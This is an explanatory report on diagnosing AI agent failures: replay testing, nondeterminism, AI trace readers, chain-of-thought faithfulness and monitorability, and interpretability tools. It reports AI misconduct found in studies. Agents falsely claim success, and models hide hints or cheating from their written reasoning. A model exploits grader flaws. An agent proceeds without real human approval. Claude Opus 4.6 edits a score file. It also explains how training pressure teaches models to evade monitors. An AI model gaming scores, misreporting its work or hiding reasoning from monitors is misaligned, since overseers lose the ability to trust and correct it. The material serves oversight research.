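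Annotators agreed much more closely in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). All three chose the same step in 74% of 536 failures, and at least two did in 96%. They had practised together and were all looking for the earliest step that somebody could act on, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what a correct run should look like. So some of the disagreement probably comes from how the task is defined. A company could reduce this disagreement by writing down what its agent is supposed to do at each stage, which it needs for repairs anyway.

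### Testing a suspect by replay

A developer who suspects a step can test it by replay, running a recorded run again from that step, either unchanged or with one thing altered. SymTrace, a replay tool from Luan and colleagues, saves every request to a model or tool during the original run, along with the reply. To replay the run, it restarts the agent from the same initial state and intercepts each request. If the request matches the saved one, SymTrace returns the saved reply instead of calling the model or tool. If it doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace makes the change, and the models and tools run live from then on.

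A developer can test a repair by rerunning the agent from the suspect step, which keeps the earlier steps fixed. If the developer restarts the whole task instead, the agent may take a different route and never reach that step, so a success is weak evidence that the repair worked.

Suppose the shop's developer replays the kettle refund from the policy search, 20 times with the old policy and 20 times with the current one. With the old policy, 18 runs pay the wrong amount. With the current policy, 3 do. The failure rates are 90% and 15%, a difference of 75 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

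√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) ≈ 0.104,

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 95 points. This formula is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0 or 100%. Newcombe's method, which copes with them better, gives about 46 to 87. Either way, the old policy caused most of the failures. The 3 remaining failures suggest a second, smaller fault, perhaps in how the model reads the 14-day rule.

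One replay of each version would have been much weaker evidence. Two of the 20 unchanged runs paid the right amount, so a single success after a correction could be luck. Luck is more likely when the failure is less consistent. If a failure recurs in only 70% of unchanged replays, an edit that does nothing has a 30% chance of appearing to fix it. A developer who tries one useless edit at each of ten steps, with one replay each, has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing at least one apparent fix.

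Real failures can be about this inconsistent. Luan and colleagues reran their 536 failed tasks from the beginning, and the same failure recurred 68% of the time. For 41% of the tasks, it recurred in all three attempts. Replaying the saved steps raised these figures to 81% and 52%. Trying again, with or without feedback on the failed answer, fixed at most 7% of the failures within three attempts, so many of the reruns that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way. Correcting the suspicious step fixed 20% in one attempt, nearly three times as many, but most runs still failed after the correction.

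Running twenty replays for every step of a long run would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to have an AI reader choose which steps to test. *DoVer* (2025) automates both the choice and the replay. A model proposes a faulty step and an edit, and the system replays the run with the edit and compares the result with the original on success and partial progress. Replay can rule out a wrongly chosen step, but the AI reader still has to propose the right one. When Chen and colleagues let their AI reader rerun the agent to check its choices, its accuracy on the exact step rose only from 30% to 33%.

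*AgenTracer* uses replay to produce training data. It labels failures by changing steps and rerunning them, and by inserting faults, then trains a small model to find the faulty step by reading the trace, without replay.

### Why identical replays differ

Luan and colleagues set the temperature to zero in all their tests. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should give the same output, but the outputs of hosted models still vary.

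The cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions for each token. A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server splits up the sums. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

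Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

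The researchers rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version, about 60% longer than with the ordinary software.

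That might be acceptable for an investigation, but the provider has to make the change, because a deployer doesn't control how a hosted model is batched. The change also wouldn't make a whole run repeatable, since an agent's searches can return new results and a website may have changed since the original run. Developers would still need many replays. Even if a model always gives the same reply to one exact prompt, they have to find out whether the repair works when a customer words the request differently.

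### Actions that nobody should repeat

The 40 kettle replays would be a bad idea on the shop's live system, because the customer could receive 40 refunds. SymTrace returns saved replies only for the steps before the change. Later steps use the live tools, and these steps include the payment, which comes after the policy search. Luan and colleagues say their method's guarantee holds only if everything outside the agent that affects the run is reset, restored or isolated.

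The simplest way to avoid making real payments during a replay is to connect the agent to a test account, or to a stand-in tool that returns "payment accepted" without paying anyone. Many payment services also accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. This prevents accidental double payments but helps little in a replay, because the payment amount in the corrected run is different.

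A stand-in tool works well as long as the developer knows what the real tool would have replied. In the kettle case, the reply is easy to predict. But if the change makes the agent ask a question it never asked in the original run, there is no saved reply. The developer then has to write one, and the result depends partly on what they wrote.

If the company kept a copy of its database from before the run, restoring that copy solves the problem for the database. Nobody can reset another company's agent or undo the effect of an email a customer has already read. In those cases, a developer can test the steps up to the outside action but has to rely on the trace for what happened afterwards.

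### Tools for one run and for thousands

People could edit earlier messages in chat interfaces before they could do so for teams of agents. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes that OpenAI's Playground allows such edits only in a chat with a single model, and that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can pause a run at chosen points for inspection. The paper introduces AGDebugger, which lets a developer edit an earlier message between agents and continue the run from there. The researchers studied how 14 participants used these edits to steer the agents.

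*In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, a JetBrains plugin for PyCharm, the company's program for writing and running Python code. When a developer clicks Run, the plugin records a trace and displays it beside the code while the agent is still working. The developer can also click a button to turn a recorded run into a test case, then use it to check that a repaired fault hasn't come back in a later version.

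JetBrains' survey suggests a need for this, since 58% of respondents tested their AI features by hand and 23% built automated tests with specialised tools. The evidence that the plugin helps is weaker. It gained 970 users in its first four weeks, and 26% of those who installed it were still active in the fourth. About 40% of those who installed it from a pop-up recorded at least one trace, compared with 12% of those who came from other sources, mostly because the first version supported only LangGraph. These figures show that some developers kept using the plugin, but Sokolov and colleagues didn't test whether it helped them find faults faster.

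Stepping through one run won't reveal a fault that shows up only across many. Transluce, a research laboratory, built Docent to help people analyse large collections of agent transcripts, each of which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. In one demonstration, GPT-4o was attempting InterCode, a set of computing tasks that researchers use to assess AI hacking ability. Docent showed that the agent kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

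No step in those failed runs needed correcting. A developer who looked only for the agent's mistakes might have needlessly rewritten its instructions, and a safety researcher doing the same would have underestimated what the model could do. Docent also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to search for. After repeatedly failing one task, GPT-4o began writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

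### Checking the AI reader

An AI reader can misread a trace or believe an agent that falsely reports success. The most direct protection is to make the reader cite evidence and have something else check the citation.

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron around this idea. One model investigates the trace and the final state of the files or accounts that the agent worked on. Each claim must include the location of its evidence. Ordinary software checks exact values against the record, so a claim that a lookup returned $200 fails if the record shows $250. If a claim needs interpretation, a second model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. In one example, an agent replied that it had updated a spending report, but the report gave the user's Amazon total as $1,147, while the account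 data in the trace added up to $1,832.48.

The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version. It caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The faults were inserted, so Xu and Gao's warning applies. However, Sauron was not trained on the answers, and it also did well on the natural errors in TRAIL.

Checking citations catches false claims, but it can't catch a fault the reader never mentioned. It also can't prove that a correctly quoted error caused the failure. That requires replay or a similar method. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a reader for software tasks that can run the code and its tests in a sealed environment. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human experts reached 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between the experts themselves. Weaker models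 too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. A company using one of them might keep looking for missing packages when the agent was at fault.

Even a good reader produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the shop used a reader with Sauron's error rates to check all 50,000 daily runs, 20 of which used the old returns policy. It would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. The shop could group similar alarms and have a person read a few from each group, because 19 alarms about the same outdated document would stand out.

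Somebody also has to read runs that the AI reader passed, since its alarms don't show what it missed. If a person reads 100 of these runs at random and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed faults could still be as high as 3%, or about 1,500 runs a day at the shop. A better check is to mix known failures from past complaints into the day's runs and count how many the AI reader catches.

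## What the model's written reasoning shows

If the shop captures content, the span in which its model requested a $64 refund may also contain some written reasoning: the customer opened the kettle, the policy deducts 20%, and 20% of $80 is $16. A developer could spot the 20% rule there without opening another span. But those lines may not describe how the model arrived at $64.

### Why the text can affect the answer

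A language model produces each token, in both its reasoning and its answer, by running a fixed series of calculations called layers. When it writes "$16", that figure becomes part of the context window, and the model computes every later token partly from it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, compares a model's written reasoning to working memory. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can fit must therefore pass through the text.

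Companies now train many models to reason at length before they answer. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, software scores the final answers, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If nobody scores the reasoning, it can contain things the company has trained the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its output by altering that reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that told it to leave an expected name out of the answer. One sentence advised against naming Einstein on the grounds that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title reports, the insertions changed the outputs and the models didn't disclose it.

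*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and much less in others.

### Sarkar's objection

The layers can also do a lot of computation that does not appear in the written reasoning. A model may in effect have fixed its answer before it writes any reasoning, and then produce a plausible argument for it.

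When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation would draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the calculations behind the answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model without access to these can't report them, and that its explanations are "outputs like any other". He calls them exoplanations because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe.

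His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar still finds uses for such text. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, an explanation of what the formula does helps the user check it, regardless of how the model produced the formula. He wants the software to warn users that the model can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

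The objection is most convincing for explanations that come after the answer. If the kettle's owner asks the assistant why she got only $64, its reply can't have influenced the refund. Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, and so can be part of the process that produces it. Sarkar's premise about access is also too strong for transformers, which reuse some intermediate results from earlier tokens. But a model could access those results and still describe them wrongly, so researchers have to measure how often the text leaves out something that affected the answer.

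### The hint test

The most common measurement plants a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the remaining reasoning texts acknowledge the hint.

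The faithfulness rate is

cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it ÷ all cases where the hint changed the answer.

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions, the hint changes 120 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those cases. The rate is 30/120, or 25%. The other 380 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

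Removing the hint changed the model's answer, so reasoning that didn't mention the hint left something out. A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the whole account is accurate, since the rest of the reasoning could still be wrong.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not necessarily a complete one. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to use them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

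Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. The rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. He scored 10,276 reasoning texts in two ways. In the first, one AI judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second passed any text that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three AI judges.

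| Hint | One AI judge (%) | Keywords, then three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took the answer from a protected database | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

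The gap in the professor case probably reflects the difference between mentioning an influence and admitting to it. A model can write that a professor favours B, argue for B on other grounds, and still pass the keyword test. Someone auditing the shop's agent would want the stricter standard, which requires the model to admit the influence.

In Young's figures, the ranking of models changes with the method, although he says it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with the single judge and first with the keywords, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% with the single judge, far above the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his blunter hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model all contributed to the gap. These percentages depend too much on the method to serve as a safety rating.

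A cruder keyword count found that, averaged over the models, about 87% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released for download, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only final answers would therefore miss most mentions of the hint.

### Does leaving something out make the reasoning false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test. A model does many calculations at once, and a step-by-step text can't include all of them, so an omission doesn't show that the stated steps played no part. The hint might have led the model to an argument that it then wrote down and used. The paper also found that giving models more room to reason raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

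This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning fake, but it doesn't help the shop's customer much. If her spelling changed the decision, she would want to know that, even if the argument about the 30-day limit was a real step in reaching the refusal.

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unfaithful answers to 16.3% of the pairs, ChatGPT-4o to 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 to 5.3%.

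The shop could run a similar check on its own agent. It could submit a refund request in two versions, one with the customer's spelling and one with the spelling corrected, and repeat each enough times to rule out chance. This would show whether the spelling affects the agent's decision, whether or not that influence appears in the written reasoning.

### Why hard tasks are a better case

All these tests involve influences that a model can act on without writing out any steps. A model given the hint "the answer is B" can use it between one token and the next. If the hint instead gave the answer as the remainder from dividing two eight-digit numbers, most models would have to write out the division to use it, and a reader would see it in the text.

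Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down from reasoning that it only tends to write down. On a hard enough task, the model needs the text to hold its intermediate results, and people can usually follow them because the model learned from human writing. On an easy task, it may write its reasons out of habit, which training can change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It advises against taking everything in the reasoning at face value, but its experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR sees the text as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, rather than as the model's account of its own thinking.

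The written reasoning therefore gives the shop only weak evidence that a customer's spelling made no difference, because spelling can bias a model's answer without the model reasoning about it. The reasoning is better evidence of how an agent planned a 40-step run.

Written reasoning can also add information that a trace of the agent's actions lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, on simulated hacking tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, an investigator might conclude that the model had mistaken them for approval.

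Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from hard tasks has limits. A model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some damaging actions, such as paying a refund into the wrong account, need hardly any thought. Fewer tasks also require written reasoning as models get better at working without it. According to OpenAI, the Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra.

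### Measuring what a monitor can tell

Companies that use a model's reasoning text for oversight usually have a second AI model, called a monitor, read it and flag anything suspicious. They care less about whether the text is complete than about its monitorability, the researchers' term for whether a monitor can use the text to work out what the first model did.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use long multiplication to explain the difference between reasoning that is faithful and reasoning that a monitor can follow. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may skip that step. Its reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. A monitor can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or presents it in a form the monitor can't understand.

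Their test suite, which OpenAI uses for its own models, has three kinds of task:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps the model used, such as a particular theorem.
- **Outcome-property:** the researchers can check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor tries to detect it from the reasoning.

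The main score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it catches 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but clears no honest runs, so it scores zero.

Intervention tests need an extra step because a model can give the hinted answer by chance. Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. The hint's effect is the rate of hinted answers with the hint minus the rate without it. If those rates are 80% and 20%, the effect is 60 percentage points, and the hint accounts for about three quarters (60/80) of the hinted answers in the runs that included it, though nobody can tell which ones.

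Some questions show a large effect only by chance, so the researchers use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to choose the questions and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies if its effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. With 18 runs a side, a rise from 9 hinted answers to 15 would qualify, but a rise from 9 to 12 would not. In a test of whether a model deliberately underperformed, an earlier version of the method had shown monitorability falling while OpenAI trained the model. The new method showed that the fall was noise. Hint tests that run each question only once with the hint and once without are open to the same error.

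The outcome tests are the most relevant to oversight because they cover conduct that somebody might need to stop. A good score on naming theorems shows that the model writes out its mathematics, but it may be only weak evidence that a monitor would notice fraud.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that takes less work, in which a language model rates whether the reasoning is understandable and whether it covers what a reader needs. A company could use these ratings to notice that its model's reasoning is becoming harder to read, but the rater can't detect an influence that the text leaves out.

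### How training can spoil the evidence

Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes cheats on programming tasks and writes about doing so in its reasoning. During training, the company starts lowering the model's score whenever a monitor finds mentions of cheating in that reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Both avoid it equally well because the penalty depends only on the text, but the second also preserves any reward from cheating.

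*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) compared training runs that were identical except for the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. In some runs the monitor reported almost nothing and the model seldom cheated, while in others the monitor reported equally little and the model cheated nearly all the time. A company that looked only at the monitor could not tell these models apart, and it would also have lost the text that first revealed the problem.

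Korbak and colleagues warn that pressure can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout* cites experiments in which training on outputs alone made the reasoning less revealing, and the change carried over to other tasks. Publishing the reasoning might add to the pressure, since a company that shows it to customers has a commercial motive to make it look harmless. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to publish it.

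*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data. Korbak and colleagues concede that correcting the reasoning directly might make the model safer, perhaps by enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy is to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning text and to keep testing it.

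### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

Most of the drop in the ordinary tests, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, came from shorter reasoning. Astra often wrote little and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared texts of similar length, but it remained on a few tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical argument, much as in the hint tests. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

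A monitor given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but a monitor given everything, including the written reasoning, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. Sol was the monitor in these comparisons, and it may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily.

Astra also has more control over its reasoning than Sol. One set of tests measures whether a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase. For texts of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16%. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of instruction and the test.

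Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that required written reasoning, which fits the argument about hard tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results include only misconduct that was detected, and misconduct is harder to detect in a model that is harder to monitor.

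The cause of the increase in control is still unclear. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant part of Astra's training graded the reasoning directly, so a ban on such grading may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI also doubts that changes in Astra's architecture explain the increase. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token is written. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models no longer needed to write their reasoning in words.

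OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It had not published that limit when it released Astra. It is studying alternatives, including monitoring the numbers inside the model instead of the text.

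## Tracing the computation inside the model

A model's internal activity can provide evidence about what caused an output without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people but had to find its own way of doing it.

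Evidence like this takes far more work to get than a trace or written reasoning, and most people who use AI systems can't get it.

### Building an attribution graph

The addition result came from an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal signals that led a model to produce one token, with a number on each connection. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

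Researchers start by replacing part of the model with something easier to read. Each layer of a transformer typically has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. An MLP is made of many small units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so readers learn very little from a list of active neurons.

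A cross-layer transcoder substitutes for the MLPs. It approximates their outputs using sparse features, units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

In an 18-layer research model, the best substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half the test prompts, although the test left out the easiest ones. So for each prompt they study, the researchers measure the differences between the substitute's outputs and the real ones and add them back as "error nodes". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt,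 but it may compute that output differently.

The next step is to calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. For a source *s* and a target *t*, the contribution is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is how active the source is and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the effective weight between the two. The effective weight adds up all the routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature, including routes on which attention carries the signal to a later token. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, along with some scaling factors. Otherwise a change in the source could also change which tokens the model draws on, and no single weight would describe the connection. With these fixed, the target's total input is just the sum of the contributions, and the target becomes active if the total passes its threshold.

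For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might be:

| Source | Activity | Effective weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
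| "Say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active. Without the contribution from Texas, the total would be 1.0 and the feature would stay inactive.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. For each node, the program converts the inputs to shares of their total, ignoring their signs. Texas supplies 2.0 of the 3.8 here, or 53%. If Dallas supplies 70% of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" has a strength of 0.70 × 0.53, or about 37%. The program adds up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output and removes the nodes with the least influence. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, which measures how much of the input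 to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87 but left about four times as many nodes for a person to read.

People still have to work out what the features mean, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and then group similar features. It is easy to misinterpret a feature. Ameisen and colleagues initially thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They found the mistake by checking the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody can check every possible case for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request.

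### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state before naming its capital. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well.

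Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between many pairs of features in the graph with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. The tests in the case studies were fairly forgiving, because the researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

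The same method can sometimes show how written reasoning became unfaithful, whereas a hint test shows only that it left something out. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and told it that someone had already found the final answer to be 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, getting 0.8 from the suggested 4 and the 5 it would later multiply by. Suppressing the features for those numbers moved its value for the cosine away from 0.8.

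When it wasn't given a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. That is weaker evidence than the path from 4 to 0.8, because Lindsey and colleagues couldn't rule out that their method had missed one. They also began with a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor often won't have.

In another case, closer to a real audit, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. The training had also penalised the model for mentioning those flaws. A feature related to the flaws was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only 1 of 100 cases without the chat formatting. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the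 probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Asking the model about its aims would have been little use, because its training had discouraged an honest answer.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A practiced reader could usually understand a graph in one or two hours, not counting the tests afterwards. At two hours each, an analyst could read four graphs in a working day and might learn something useful from one. The shop handles 50,000 runs a day, and each reply has dozens of tokens someone could ask about.

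Many of the failures come from the fixed attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. It correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the tokens that follow "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right date, because that step depended on attention. The same problem might well arise when an agent has to choose between five search results.

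Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, because they feed into other nodes but nothing in the graph feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the capitals and spelling of a request for password-stealing software, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. A graph also shows only active features by default, so it is hard to tell from one why a model failed to refuse.

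In the headphones case, the shop suspects that the agent refused a refund because of the customer's spelling. A graph might show a path from the misspelt words through features for young people to the refusal. If suppressing those features made the agent approve the refund, the shop would have strong evidence of bias. But the graph would not show the effect if the spelling changed which part of the returns policy the model attended to, so the absence of such a path would be only weak evidence that the agent was unbiased. Lindsey and colleagues likewise see a significant chance that their method would miss the calculation that mattered in a safety audit.

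### Reading unwritten words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a quicker way to read a model's internal activity. It doesn't need a transcoder or handwritten labels. For each layer and token, it lists the words that the activity there tends to make the model write.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change in a layer's activity affects the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. For new activity *h* in that layer, the scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are

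softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's table for turning its final activity into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts picks out activity that could in general lead the model to write a word, even if it doesn't write it this time.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its appearance alone doesn't show that the model used it, so the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

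These patterns seem to have a large effect for their size. The researchers split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part made of lens patterns, which accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice. Swapping the lens part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

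Anthropic has used the lens in safety tests. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. A trace would show the edit, and the lens adds useful, though still correlational, evidence that the model represented the edit as manipulation.

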